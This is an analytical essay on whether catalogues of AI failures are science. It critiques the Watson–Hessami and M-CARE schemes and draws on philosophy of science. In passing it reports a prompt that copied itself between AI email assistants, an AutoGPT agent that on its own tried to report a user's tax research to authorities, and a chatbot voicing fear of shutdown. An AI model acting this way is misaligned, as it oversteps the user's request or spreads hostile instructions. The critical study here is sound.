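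Watson and Hessami give one illustrative source for each dysfunction, and the quality varies a lot. For Synthetic Confabulation, they cite the case of a lawyer who used ChatGPT for research and got fictitious cases, which is a very clear example. For Contagious Misalignment Syndrome, they cite an experiment in which researchers wrote a prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another.

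But eight of the 32 entries are based on the behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and three of those eight cite the same New York Times article. In that article and others, the chatbot supposedly shows several disorders, including "Existential Anxiety", "Operational Anomie" and "Parasitic Hyperempathy". A quarter of the catalogue may describe the failures of one product under different names.

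Other entries don't fit the catalogue's own definitions. "Cross-Session Context Shunting" is when one user's data turns up in another user's session. Watson and Hessami list its training factors as "N/A (implementation bug)", yet they define a pathology as something beyond simple bugs. "Übermenschal Ascendancy" is when a self-improving superintelligence discards human values. Its example is an AutoGPT agent that was researching taxes, decided to report its findings to the tax authorities, and tried to do so through outdated software interfaces. The agent did something it wasn't asked to do, which is worth recording, but that isn't evidence that it discarded human values.

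Watson and Hessami say that matching examples to disorders is interpretive and that their framework still needs extensive empirical testing. As a list of hypotheses, the framework is imaginative and sometimes useful. It is a poor guide to how many kinds of AI failure exist, because its count of 32 depends on how finely they chose to divide a small amount of evidence.

### Case reports for models

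*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), another medical scheme, puts more weight on documenting individual cases. Jihoon Jeong, who has a medical degree and works at the Korean research institute DGIST, adapted it from the case report, in which a doctor describes one patient in a standard format so that other doctors can recognise the same condition.

An M-CARE report has 13 sections. The first few identify the model and its instructions, state what prompted the investigation, describe what happened, and explain how the observations were made. Later ones cover the model's history, the findings, a diagnosis, other possible diagnoses and a structured assessment. The report then discusses treatment, includes the model's own account if there is one, and ends with a prognosis and a plan for follow-up. The section on other possible diagnoses, which most incident catalogues lack, is a good idea because it makes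 the writer consider whether something else could have produced the same behaviour.

Jeong calls a model's trained weights its "Core" and everything around them, including instructions, memory and hardware, its "Shell". The 20 published cases fall into five categories:

- side effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly (seven cases)
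- instructions that override the model's default behaviour (four)
- problems with context and memory (two)
- differences in how stable or changeable the Core is (three)
- stress, methodology and boundary conditions (five)

These add up to 21 because the categories can overlap. "Shell Rigidity Syndrome", in which a model follows its instructions too closely, is in both of the first two categories.

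Each case also has an evidence level. Level 1 is anecdote or self-report, Level 2 has partial controls, Level 3 is a controlled experiment, and Level 4 requires a different research group to replicate the experiment. The eight field cases are all at Level 1. Of the eight laboratory cases, seven are at Level 2 and one is at Level 3. The four cases from published sources are at Level 2, and no case reaches Level 4.

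The field cases are weaker than one might expect from their number, because they are all self-reports by one AI agent, Hazel_OC, on a social platform called Moltbook. In "Clarification Aversion Syndrome", the agent reported that it had received 312 instructions in 30 days, 76 of them ambiguous, and had never asked a clarifying question. It said it got 54% of the ambiguous ones right. After it received an explicit rule about asking for clarification, it reported ten days without having to redo any work.

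These numbers are precise, but they come from the system whose reliability is in doubt. The diagnosis also relies partly on the agent's theory that RLHF had taught it to avoid looking uncertain. Jeong acknowledges that the self-reports may be inaccurate and that four of the agent's conditions could be aspects of one behavioural profile. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find agents that have one condition without the others.

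### The one controlled experiment

The Level 3 case is "Shell-Induced Behavioral Override", in which instructions reverse what a model would do by default. Jeong had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get three points each, and if both defect, they get one each. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other gets nothing. The game had an 85% chance of continuing after each round, which gives a match an expected length of about seven rounds.

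For ten matches, Jeong told one copy to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other to play carefully and never lose. Neither instruction mentioned defecting. The cooperation rate was about 20%, and the aggressive copy won six matches and drew four. In another ten matches without these instructions, both players cooperated in about 95% of rounds and nine matches were draws.

That difference is large and hard to attribute to chance, even with so few matches. Instructions can clearly change a model's play dramatically, but without a third set of matches using a neutral instruction, we can't tell how much of the change came from their content. It's also debatable whether this is a disorder, since the copy that Jeong told to win did win more often. Jeong argues that the instructions did harm because two defectors earn two points a round between them, while two cooperators would earn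 six.

Jeong then tried instructions in four other games and calculated an index of their influence, where 0 means no change in behaviour and 1 means a complete reversal.

| Game | Measure | Without instructions | With instructions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperation rate | about 95% | about 20% | 0.75 |
| Poker | mix of actions, such as folding before the first shared cards | 52% folded | 91% folded (one of three strategies) | 0.65 |
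| Avalon, a hidden-role game | round of first sabotage, out of five | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
| Codenames, a word game | clues linking three or more words | 54% | 76% | 0.35 |
| Chess | games drawn | 56% | 80% | 0.10 |

Jeong concludes that instructions matter less when a game has more possible moves, when the model already has good prior knowledge of the game, and when the instructions concern long-term plans instead of the next move. This is plausible because a model told to be aggressive has an obvious way to do it when it can only cooperate or defect. In chess it may have 30 legal moves, and its training data includes a great deal of chess.

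The numbers don't support the ranking very well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the index is the difference between the two rates, 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The same subtraction gives 0.22 for Avalon (after dividing the rounds by five), 0.22 for Codenames and 0.24 for chess, so chess changed slightly more than the other two. The main text labels the published values of 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10 as "rescaled" but gives no formula, and the order of these three games depends entirely on that step. Jeong warns against comparing the distances between games because the measures differ, but maintains that the ranking is robust, which nobody else can check without the formula. Three explanatory factors are also a lot to draw from five games.

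The experiment supports only one of the 20 cases, and most of the others involve different behaviours and supposed causes. All 20 cases come from one research group. Two Claude-based assistants, which Jeong credits as research collaborators, helped with the experiments and analysis. The main subject was also a Claude model, so replication by another group with other models would be especially valuable.

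### Symptom or mechanism?

Jeong sorts cases by what causes a behaviour, and gives the example of two models that both hallucinate. One learned false information from its training data, while the other has instructions to answer whether or not it is confident. A user sees a confident falsehood in both cases, but the first model needs better training data and the second needs different instructions. If a catalogue lists both under "hallucination", a developer who copies the remedy from one case to the other will waste the effort.

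Medicine had the same problem in the seventeenth century, when Thomas Sydenham grouped fevers by their timing. This put malaria, typhoid and an infection of the heart's lining in the same class because all three can cause a fever that comes and goes, even though they need different treatments. In the nineteenth century, Rudolf Virchow's work on cells started the move towards classifying diseases by what had gone wrong in the body.

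Sorting failures by mechanism would be better for anyone trying to fix a system, but coders usually don't know the mechanism. Pittaras and McGregor concede that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents, and even their coders, who were PhD-level researchers and engineers, could call only about half of their labels "known". Someone with access to the two hallucinating models could remove the instructions and ask the same questions again. If the falsehoods disappeared, the instructions probably caused them. Jeong's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment makes this kind of comparison, and it may be a more useful contribution than the index. But an editor who has only a newspaper article about a lawyer's invented citations can't run such a test.

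Sorting by symptom also has some advantages. A description of what a system did stays true when experts change their minds about why. What the system did is also the part of an event that a journalist is most likely to have reported correctly. Jeong's own example of what case reports can achieve is the discovery of AIDS. Doctors first recognised it from a cluster of unusual infections in previously healthy young men, whom they had to group by symptoms because nobody yet knew the cause.

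Medical names blur this distinction because they sound like explanations. In a small test of their scheme, Watson and Hessami gave volunteers a description of Incident 72 in which the system "hallucinated hostile intent" and made "an apophenic causal leap" (apophenia is seeing meaningful patterns where there are none). The volunteers had to choose between a phobic reaction to a prompt, a disorder of seeing false patterns, and a failure to use a tool correctly. They couldn't answer that a translation system had mistranslated something. In another description, a bug in a sorting routine written by DeepMind's AlphaDev "signaled internal subagents optimizing conflicting goals", but the description gives no evidence that AlphaDev had any subagents.

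Both nosologies answer the charge that they treat machines as people. Watson and Hessami say that their terms are analogies and that, as far as anyone can tell, machines don't suffer from mental illness. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) goes further and claims a "structural isomorphism" with medicine, because a doctor can't see a patient's liver and an engineer can't see why a model hallucinates, so both must diagnose from outward signs and tests. This is a fair argument for borrowing medicine's procedures, but it doesn't justify borrowing the names of its diseases, which imply causes that may not apply to machines.

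Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. In one, GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less so after reading a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have given the answers its training text makes likely, without any state resembling anxiety.

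None of the audited studies of machines trained on text had run a test to rule out that the machine was imitating its training text. The audit doesn't cover either nosology, and two language models did its coding without a human check, but the same doubt applies to the Bing chatbot's "Existential Anxiety". People have written many stories about machines that are afraid of being switched off, and a model trained on those stories can produce the same lines whether or not it has any aversion to being shut down. Naming the class "Said it was afraid of being shut down" would describe only what somebody observed.

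A public catalogue would probably work best if it sorted cases by behaviour and recorded the mechanism in a separate field, marked "known" or "potential" as in Goals, Methods and Failures. Incident 72 would be classed as a mistranslation, with its cause marked "potential". If Facebook ever published what went wrong inside its translator, an editor could update the cause without reclassifying the case.

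## Must a science predict?

An editor who files Incident 72 as a mistranslation has recorded something that happened and forecast nothing. A critic can object to the whole activity in four steps:

1. Scientific claims must be open to test.
2. The test of a claim is whether its predictions come true.
3. A catalogue of past failures predicts nothing.
4. A catalogue of past failures is therefore not science.

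Step 3 depends on what the catalogues contain. Steps 1 and 2 are about science in general, and philosophers have been arguing over them for about a century.

### Popper's risky predictions

In 1919, Karl Popper was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler work with poor children in Vienna. Adler traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. When Popper described a child who didn't seem to fit this theory, Adler easily explained the case without having met the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure. Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to the thousand.

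In *Science*, a lecture on how he came to the philosophy of science, Popper (1957) used a story to show how easily a theory can be confirmed. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another man dies trying to save it. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that the theory would fail to explain. Adler's admirers counted this in the theory's favour, but Popper came to think it was the theory's flaw.

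Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that the sun bends starlight. Stars near the sun should therefore appear slightly further from it than their positions in night photographs would indicate. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919, when the sun's glare didn't hide them, and found the shift. If the shift had been absent, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when the prediction was risky, meaning that people without the theory would have expected something else. He also concluded that a theory isn't scientific if no conceivable event could refute it.

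Most of steps 1 and 2 are in that lecture, but it supports the critic of catalogues less than it seems to. Popper asked when a *theory* is scientific. A single catalogue entry passes his test easily, because anyone who went to Toyooka and found an undamaged wall would have reason to doubt that a bus had hit it. He also didn't think failing the test made an idea worthless, and he expected some of Freud's and Adler's observations to become part of a testable psychology one day.

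A catalogue's classes are more open to the charge of being unfalsifiable than its entries are. If a coder can always find some disorder to fit whatever a chatbot did, no behavior could count against the taxonomy, which was Popper's objection to Adler's theory.

### Explanation as prediction after the event

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave another reason to want predictions: a person who couldn't have predicted an event, given the facts in time, hasn't fully explained it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, began with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands by more than the glass did. Anyone who knows the facts about this thermometer and the general laws about heat can deduce what the mercury will do.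 In symbols,

*C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>k</sub>, *L*<sub>1</sub>, …, *L*<sub>r</sub> ⟹ *E*

Each *C* is a particular condition (such as the hot water), each *L* is a general law, and *E* describes the event. *E* must follow logically from the conditions and laws, and the deduction must depend on the laws. The conditions and laws must also be testable and true.

On this account, explanation and prediction are the same argument used at different times. We explain *E* when we derive it from conditions and laws after learning that it has happened, and we predict *E* when we derive it before it happens.

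Hempel and Oppenheim's example of a poor explanation is that a car turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. The statement includes no laws and too few conditions, so nobody could have predicted the accident from it. The city's notice about the Toyooka bus is incomplete in the same way, since buses presumably meet oncoming vehicles regularly without hitting a wall.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that science aims "not merely to record the phenomena of our experience" but to generalise from them, so that people can anticipate new events and partly control them. By that standard, a catalogue of burst tyres would at best be raw material. They allowed, however, that an incomplete explanation can point to a correlation and suggest where to look next. McGregor's product manager, who reads about YouTube Kids before writing her own requirements, needs little more than that kind of guidance.

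### Fitting the cases you already have

The critic can also distrust any scheme built after the cases came in. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if its author designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, yet people often credit him with predicting it, because he seems not to have used it when he built his theory.

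Passing off an accommodation as a prediction seems dishonest. *State of the field*, a paper on why novel prediction matters, suggests a natural reason: a scientist who does this is claiming more support for her theory than she has. That reason makes sense only if accommodation supports a theory less than prediction does.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the advantage of prediction over accommodation (fitting a theory to data already known) to *overfitting*. A theory overfits when it matches the accidents in a set of data along with the real pattern. Suppose someone takes ten measurements, each with a small random error. A straight line will miss most of them slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can go through all ten points exactly, errors included, and will probably do badly on the eleventh. Success on data that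 weren't used to build a theory is evidence against overfitting, but there are other safeguards. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when it lacks such safeguards.

The Akaike Information Criterion, which the chapter *Model Selection* discusses, is one such safeguard. A common version gives each model the score

log *L* − *k*

where *L* is the probability of the data according to the best-fitting version of the model, and *k* is the number of quantities that its author can adjust. The ten-number curve fits better than the line but loses eight more points for its flexibility, since a line needs only two numbers.

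Taxonomies can overfit too. If a catalogue has 100 cases and puts each in its own class, every case fits perfectly, but the classes teach us nothing. Pittaras and McGregor let their coders add classes as they go, so no case can fail to fit. That is sensible for keeping records, but it means the good fit is no evidence that the classes are the right ones. To get such evidence, a designer could draft the classes using half of the cases, freeze them, and see how well they describe the other half. This would count as prediction by Dellsén's definition even if every case were ten years old.

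Some philosophers have held that only predictions support a hypothesis. Dellsén considers a hypothesis that has predicted a long series of results, which a scientist then modifies to fit one more. On this view, the new version would have no support, because it was designed to fit all the results, while the less adequate original would keep all of its support. Most defenders of prediction now claim only that a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method of forming hypotheses.

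Dellsén argues that accommodation, or building a hypothesis around existing data, has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has already committed to a hypothesis may be tempted to fake data that agree with it, while one who fits the hypothesis to existing data has no need to. So unless we already know whether somebody has tampered with the data, learning that the hypothesis came second should make us trust the data more. The same reasoning supports trusting a report that an editor files before anyone has a theory about it. It gives less support to examples that an author picks to illustrate classes, as Watson and Hessami did with their 32 disorders.

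### Three things "predict" can mean

The word "predict" has covered several activities so far, and the critic's argument looks quite different depending on which one is meant.

*Forecasting* is saying in advance which events will occur, when or how often. Astronomers forecast eclipses.

*Projection* is inferring the features of unexamined cases from those of examined ones. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements in his periodic table, he left a gap beneath aluminium and described the element he expected to fill it. In 1875 a French chemist found gallium, which matched the description well. Mendeleev's description was a projection rather than a forecast of an event, because gallium already existed. Projection needs a *projectible* class, one whose known members are a reliable guide to the rest. Copper objects form such a class because we can test a few and infer how well the others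 conduct electricity, which we couldn't do with objects that were just bought on a Tuesday.

*Inference about the past* means concluding from traces that something once happened. The conclusion usually suggests where more traces might be. A geologist who thinks a glacier once filled a valley will expect to find scratched rock under the soil.

Popper's criterion requires a theory to rule out some possible observation, which could be of something old, such as a fossil. People who complain that catalogues don't predict usually seem to have forecasting in mind, which the criterion doesn't require. Hempel and Oppenheim do reserve the word "prediction" for events that haven't happened yet, but they insist that the logic is the same for past events.

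### Explaining what nobody could have forecast

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the link between explanation and prediction in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959). Biologists can explain why a species died out by pointing to a change in its surroundings, even if they could not have forecast the change. Critics have complained that evolution isn't a predictive science, as TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* notes, but Scriven thought it was a mistake to demand prediction.

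His best-known example is paresis, a form of paralysis and mental decline that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and most of them never do. Syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, but a doctor who had known only about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not develop it. Hempel later replied that syphilis doesn't explain paresis any more than buying a ticket explains winning a lottery.

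Hempel may be right about the word "explain", but someone who knows that paresis requires syphilis can prevent every case of paresis by treating syphilis, without being able to forecast any of them. Hempel and Oppenheim named control as one of the aims of science, and here control doesn't depend on forecasting. The claim can also be tested, because one confirmed case of paresis in a patient who never had syphilis would refute it.

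Carol Cleland makes a similar argument about geology and palaeontology in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011). She argues that scientists who study particular past events mostly accept a hypothesis because it explains the traces those events left better than its rivals do, and rarely because it made successful predictions.

Her main case is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, palaeontologists took at least six explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite, and most suspected that nobody would ever know which was correct. Luis and Walter Alvarez measured the iridium in the thin layer of clay that marks the end of the dinosaurs' fossil record. They only wanted to estimate how long the clay had taken to settle, which they hoped to do from its iridium because meteoritic dust supplies the metal at a steady rate. The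 clay contained 30 times as much iridium as the limestone on either side.

Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust, but many asteroids and comets are rich in it, and volcanoes can bring it up from deeper down. Only the meteorite and the volcanoes could therefore explain the excess. Other researchers then found quartz grains with unusual fracture patterns in the same clay. At the time, scientists knew of such grains only from meteor craters and nuclear explosion sites, so the meteorite became the better explanation.

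Cleland calls such evidence a "smoking gun". Nobody had predicted the iridium, and she argues that even now nobody could deduce it from the meteorite hypothesis. The meteorite might have been poor in iridium, or geological processes might have dispersed the iridium. Scientists take seriously the idea that a meteorite caused the Permian extinction 250 million years ago, although they haven't found a matching iridium layer.

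Historical scientists do make predictions, but vague ones. If the meteorite killed off the ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, their fossils should continue right up to the clay. Peter Ward looked in Spain and found none within ten metres of it, which suggested they had died out thousands of years before the impact. He then moved up the coast to France, where he found plenty right up to the clay. Cleland thinks the prediction was useful mainly for deciding where to look, since the French fossils would have been just as significant if Ward had stumbled on them.

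Cleland gives a similar account of the "snowball Earth" hypothesis, that ice once covered the whole planet. Some geologists expected such a freeze to stop sediment from forming, but researchers who went to Oman to check found that sediment had formed. The philosopher Derek Turner cited this as a rare case of a failed prediction leading scientists to reject a historical hypothesis, but Cleland points out that they didn't reject it. Geologists had never agreed on how complete the freeze was, and the expectation about sediment rested on many uncertain assumptions about the ancient climate.

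A follower of Popper may find all this too forgiving, since the meteorite hypothesis survived a failed prediction in Spain, and Popper had accused Marxists of reinterpreting their theory whenever its predictions failed. But Ward looked for new evidence, which might also have gone against the hypothesis. If the ammonites had vanished early at every site, scientists would have had good reason to doubt that a meteorite killed them.

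Cleland argues persuasively that historical scientists can do without precise predictions, but she separates explanation from prediction too sharply. The iridium layer favours a meteorite over disease because a meteorite makes such a layer more likely. The meteorite hypothesis therefore affects what people should expect to find, even though nobody worked that out beforehand.

Her account fits a single incident record better than Popper's eclipse example does. The claim that a mistranslation led to an arrest in 2017 is about one past event. Police files or Facebook's logs might later support it or count against it without anyone having made a prediction.

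### Description and classification

In *Why Descriptive Science Still Matters* (2007), the entomologists David Grimaldi and Michael Engel object to the word "merely" in "merely descriptive". They point out that nobody describes an organism in isolation. A biologist selects the features that matter in comparison with related organisms and builds these comparisons into classifications, which people use to make predictions. The description of a species is a hypothesis about which individuals belong together, and later evidence such as DNA can test it.

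This defence accepts much of step 2, since it credits description with projection, which is a kind of prediction. Grimaldi and Engel were also arguing for funding for their own field, and they don't prove all the claims in their short essay. But they are right that descriptions of species can be wrong. Carl Linnaeus, who founded the modern system of naming species, described the male and female mallard as two separate species.

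*Classificatory Theory in Biology* (Leonelli, 2012) goes further, arguing that some classifications are themselves theories. One of its examples is the Gene Ontology, a shared set of defined terms that biologists use to label data about genes from many species. Its curators needed a definition of "gametogenesis", the formation of sex cells, that covered both plants and animals, and working on it helped researchers state clearly how the process differs between the two. The definition expresses knowledge that had been scattered across fields. Biologists can criticise it, and the curators can change it when new evidence goes against it.

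Such a classificatory theory has no laws like those in Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme and isn't intended to explain anything, but it still affects what biologists look for and how they interpret what they find. One possible objection is that this is only background knowledge under a grander name. Leonelli replies that background knowledge usually goes unstated, whereas calling the classification a theory alerts people that it contains claims they can dispute.

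She doesn't, however, count sorting things by a predetermined criterion as theorising, and gives the example of a biodiversity survey that uses an existing definition of species. By this standard, a coder who enters a severity level from CSET's list isn't theorising. The people who distinguished severe from moderate harm may have been theorising, if they developed the distinction by studying cases and would change it in response to new ones.

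In *Physicists undertake stamp-collecting* (2008), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, the philosopher of biology John Wilkins recalls the physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark that everything in science except physics is "stamp collecting". One of the blog's readers pointed out that Rutherford was himself classifying the sciences in order to dismiss classification. Wilkins suggests that philosophers made a similar mistake by recognising only theory-building and experimental testing as science. He wants to add classification and passive observation, which would include the work of museum curators and field biologists.

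### Stars, ducks and five patients

A star catalogue lists where each star appeared at a certain time. A reader who expects to find a star in the same place tonight is also assuming that stars don't move. In 1718 Edmond Halley compared the positions of a few bright stars with those in ancient Greek records and concluded that they had moved. He could show that the assumption was false because the old positions were accurate enough to rely on. A catalogue can be valuable science even when forecasts based on it turn out wrong.

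Descriptions of species involve projection more directly. A biologist who describes a duck from a dozen specimens is also making a claim about the ducks that nobody has caught. Such a claim can be wrong, as it was when Linnaeus described the mallard as two species, and correcting that mistake didn't require forecasting what any duck would do.

The discovery of AIDS, which Jeong used to show what case reports can achieve, is the hardest example for step 2. In June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control published one of the first reports, a short account of five young men in Los Angeles with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, two of whom had died. It raised the possibility that a shared exposure had damaged the men's immune systems, but it didn't forecast an epidemic, and scientists didn't identify the virus until 1983.

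This report of five cases of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia was plainly worth publishing in a scientific journal, and other doctors could check it against laboratory results. It also depended on earlier generalisations. Doctors noticed the cases because this pneumonia almost never occurred in people with healthy immune systems, and these men had apparently been healthy. The report showed that existing knowledge was incomplete and gave other doctors a description to compare with their own patients. It therefore encouraged the modest projection that similar patients with the same underlying problem might turn up elsewhere.

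### Did later theories make them scientific?

The critic can reply that these records count as science only because of what came afterwards. The five patients matter because researchers found a virus, and old star positions matter because astronomers used them to test theories about how the heavens move. On this view, a catalogue is scientific only if it eventually leads to a theory.

The critic has plenty of historical support. From 1952 to 1977, Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp mapped the ocean floor from depth soundings and revealed long underwater ridges with valleys running along them. Their maps are famous largely because they supported the theory that continents move, which most geologists still rejected in the 1950s. According to Grimaldi and Engel, the chairman of Heezen and Tharp's department was so angry that he fired Tharp.

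But the reply makes a record's status depend on luck. In 1690 John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal, recorded a faint star in Taurus. It was Uranus, which nobody recognised as a planet until after William Herschel came across it in 1781. Astronomers then used Flamsteed's position to help work out its orbit. If later theories make a record scientific, this entry became science about 90 years after Flamsteed wrote it, though nothing in it had changed. It seems more reasonable to say the measurement was already good in 1690. Flamsteed had put the object in the wrong class, but he had recorded where it was and when he saw it, so other people could correct him.

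Later scientists can't make an inaccurate record accurate. The depth soundings behind Tharp's maps were accurate regardless of her chairman's opinion of continental drift, so the maps could support the theory. Records made without a theory in mind can also be better evidence for it, for the reason Dellsén gives.

Classification also often comes before theory. Evolving Thoughts' *Dynamics and classification redux* (2010) gives two examples. Naturalists had sorted species into groups within groups before Darwin explained the pattern by common descent, and chemists had the periodic table before physicists explained it with quantum mechanics. In both cases, the theory explained a pattern that classification had already found. If only the explanations count as science, then Darwin and the physicists were explaining the results of work that wasn't science.

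The critic could make a weaker claim, that a record has to be *capable* of serving a theory. That seems fair. Flamsteed's entry meets this requirement because other astronomers could tell what he had measured and how. A list of "AI disasters" with no dates, sources or definitions would fail it, however many entries it had. But the requirement is only that other people can check and use the record, so the person who made it doesn't have to predict anything.

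### Horoscopes, telephone numbers and skulls

Prediction isn't what makes something a science. The 1981 report is evidence that a science doesn't need to forecast, and astrologers forecast all the time without making astrology a science.

Popper complained that astrologers make their forecasts so vague that they can hardly fail. This is often true, but an astrologer could predict that a certain man will break his leg next Tuesday. That forecast is risky and easy to check, so on a simple reading of Popper's criterion it would be scientific, though almost certainly false. Popper could partly accept this, since he never claimed that scientific theories had to be true. But he would also want to know how the astrologer responded if the forecast failed, because explaining away every failure makes a theory untestable, even if each forecast was precise.

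Popper also observed that astrology has a huge collection of evidence, in the form of horoscopes and biographies. Collecting many observations isn't enough to make something a science either, so a large catalogue of AI failures isn't scientific just because of its size.

A telephone directory is accurate, and anyone can check it. It even allows predictions, since a reader who dials a number expects a particular person to answer. It passes nearly every test the critic might propose, but nobody thinks it is science. It lacks any general claim. Someone who has checked 1,000 entries knows nothing about the next person's number, and sorting people by surname reveals little else about them. Accuracy and checkability therefore aren't sufficient to make something a science. They may well be necessary, at least as aims, because a record nobody could check would be of little use to anyone else.

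Phrenologists did make general claims. In the early nineteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties and gave each its own organ in the brain. He and his followers collected skulls, felt people's heads and compared the bumps with what they knew of each person's character. Their classes were detailed and meant to be projectible, because phrenologists claimed to read a stranger's character from the shape of the head. But the bumps don't indicate the faculties that phrenologists assigned to them. When a head didn't match its owner's character, a phrenologist could say that another faculty had counteracted the first, the sort of escape Popper noticed in Adler.

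So careful classification isn't sufficient either. Researchers also have to revise a classification when cases go against it, and phrenology is a warning to anyone who finds a taxonomy convincing because it has so many names. Phrenology is also a problem for Leonelli's argument, because a classification can express a theory and guide people's work, as she says, even when the theory is wrong.

### No single test

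Philosophers call the search for a line between science and everything else the *demarcation problem*. Larry Laudan, in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), argued that they should give it up. He held that a proper criterion must state necessary and sufficient conditions, and that no proposal had done so because the activities people call science are too varied. He thought falsifiability was an especially bad criterion, because it would count any crank theory as science if its supporters were willing to say what would prove them wrong. The belief that the Earth is flat would qualify, even though sailors have shown it to be false. Laudan thought people should ask how well the evidence supports a claim instead of whether the claim is scientific.

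His advice works well for individual claims. Whether an AI system contributed to a wrongful arrest is a question about evidence, and calling the answer "science" adds nothing. But people also have to judge whole activities. A court may have to decide whether a school can teach something as science, and Grimaldi and Engel mention a 2005 ruling that kept intelligent design out of American biology lessons on the ground that it isn't scientific. A government that wants to base policy on a catalogue also needs some view of the methods behind it, because it can't investigate every entry.

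Hjørland (2021), in *Science, Part I*, finds no agreement today on what "science" means. He follows the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene in dividing the history of the idea into four phases. From Plato and Aristotle until the early seventeenth century, science meant certain knowledge reached by deductive proof. Later thinkers still required certainty but allowed other methods, including generalising from observations. From the late nineteenth century, philosophers gave up certainty and held that a scientific method produced fallible knowledge. Since the last third of the twentieth century, many have also stopped believing that one method fits all the sciences. This leaves only fallibility, which hardly distinguishes science from anything else people do.

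The critic's first two steps belong to the third of these phases, when Popper, Hempel and Oppenheim were writing with physics as their model. In English, "science" usually means natural science, while the German *Wissenschaft* covers all scholarly research, including history. Calling a catalogue no more scientific than a good work of history would therefore not be a criticism in German.

Hjørland quotes one philosopher who thinks science is too complex for a single criterion and needs several. This view fits the examples better than Laudan's proposal to drop the question. The directory can be checked but contains no general claims, while phrenologists made general claims but kept them despite contrary evidence. The 1981 report gave a definite description and evidence that others could examine, and it bore on what doctors already believed. None of these features is enough by itself to make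 something a science, and some sciences may have more of one and less of another.

Step 1 still holds, as long as "test" includes looking for traces of the past and examining new specimens. Step 2 is false if "predicting" means forecasting. It is much more plausible if "predicting" also covers projection and inference about the past, because a general claim that gave no guidance about any unexamined case would be hard to test. But the critic then has to use the word in the same broad sense in step 3. The critic has to show that the AI Incident Database's classes support no inferences about failures that nobody has examined yet, not just that the database can't be used to forecast what will fail next March.

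## Do catalogues of AI failures predict anything?

The critic's third step is that a catalogue of past failures predicts nothing. This would be wrong if knowing the class of a case helped a reader guess something else about it. Some classes help much more than others, and philosophers were arguing about why long before anyone catalogued AI failures.

### Natural and artificial classes

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished artificial classes from natural ones. White things are an artificial class, because a person who learns that something is white can infer little else about it. Sulphur is a natural class, because a chemist who identifies a lump as sulphur knows roughly at what temperature it will melt and how it will burn, and anything new that chemists learn about one lump probably applies to the others. *Purposefulness of classification*, an article from the International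 Society for Knowledge Organization, illustrates the artificial kind with rocks sorted into ten-gram weight bands, which would be useful for posting the rocks but for little else.

Mill's contemporary William Whewell had proposed a test in 1840. He thought a classification was natural if people who sorted by different characteristics ended up with the same groups. Sorting animals by feathers gives the same group as sorting them by a beak and a pair of wings, which suggests that "bird" is more than a convenient label. A century later, the botanist John Gilmour treated naturalness as a matter of degree, with a classification being more natural the more statements it lets people make about the members of its classes.

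Gilmour's version suits AI failures because cataloguers only have to compare how much two schemes let them infer, without proving that hallucination is a real kind in the way sulphur is. Sorting incidents by whether anyone knows who built and ran the system allows at least one inference, since most of the unattributed incidents that Richards, Benn and Zilka counted involved deepfakes, whereas the first letter of the developer's name would allow almost none.

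A scheme's value also depends on what people want to infer. The philosopher John Dewey, whom ISKO quotes, pointed out that woodworkers, orchardists and artists group cherry trees differently. Similarly, people might be able to infer from an AI failure's class which regulator will get involved, but not much about what went wrong inside the model.

### What a class is worth

We can measure how projectible a class is, meaning how good a guide its known members are to the rest. Suppose a catalogue has 100 cases, and the feature we want to predict is whether anybody lost money. Class A contains 50 cases in which somebody faked a voice or a face, and class B contains 50 in which a chatbot gave false information. Somebody lost money in 45 of the cases in A and 10 of those in B.

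A person who has to guess without knowing the class should always guess that somebody lost money, because that is true of 55 cases out of 100. This produces 45 errors. A person who knows the class should guess "yes" for A and "no" for B, which produces 5 errors in A and 10 in B, or 15 altogether. The share of errors that the classes remove is

(45 − 15) / 45 = 2/3

Statisticians call this fraction lambda. It is 0 if the classes don't improve the guesses and 1 if they remove every error.

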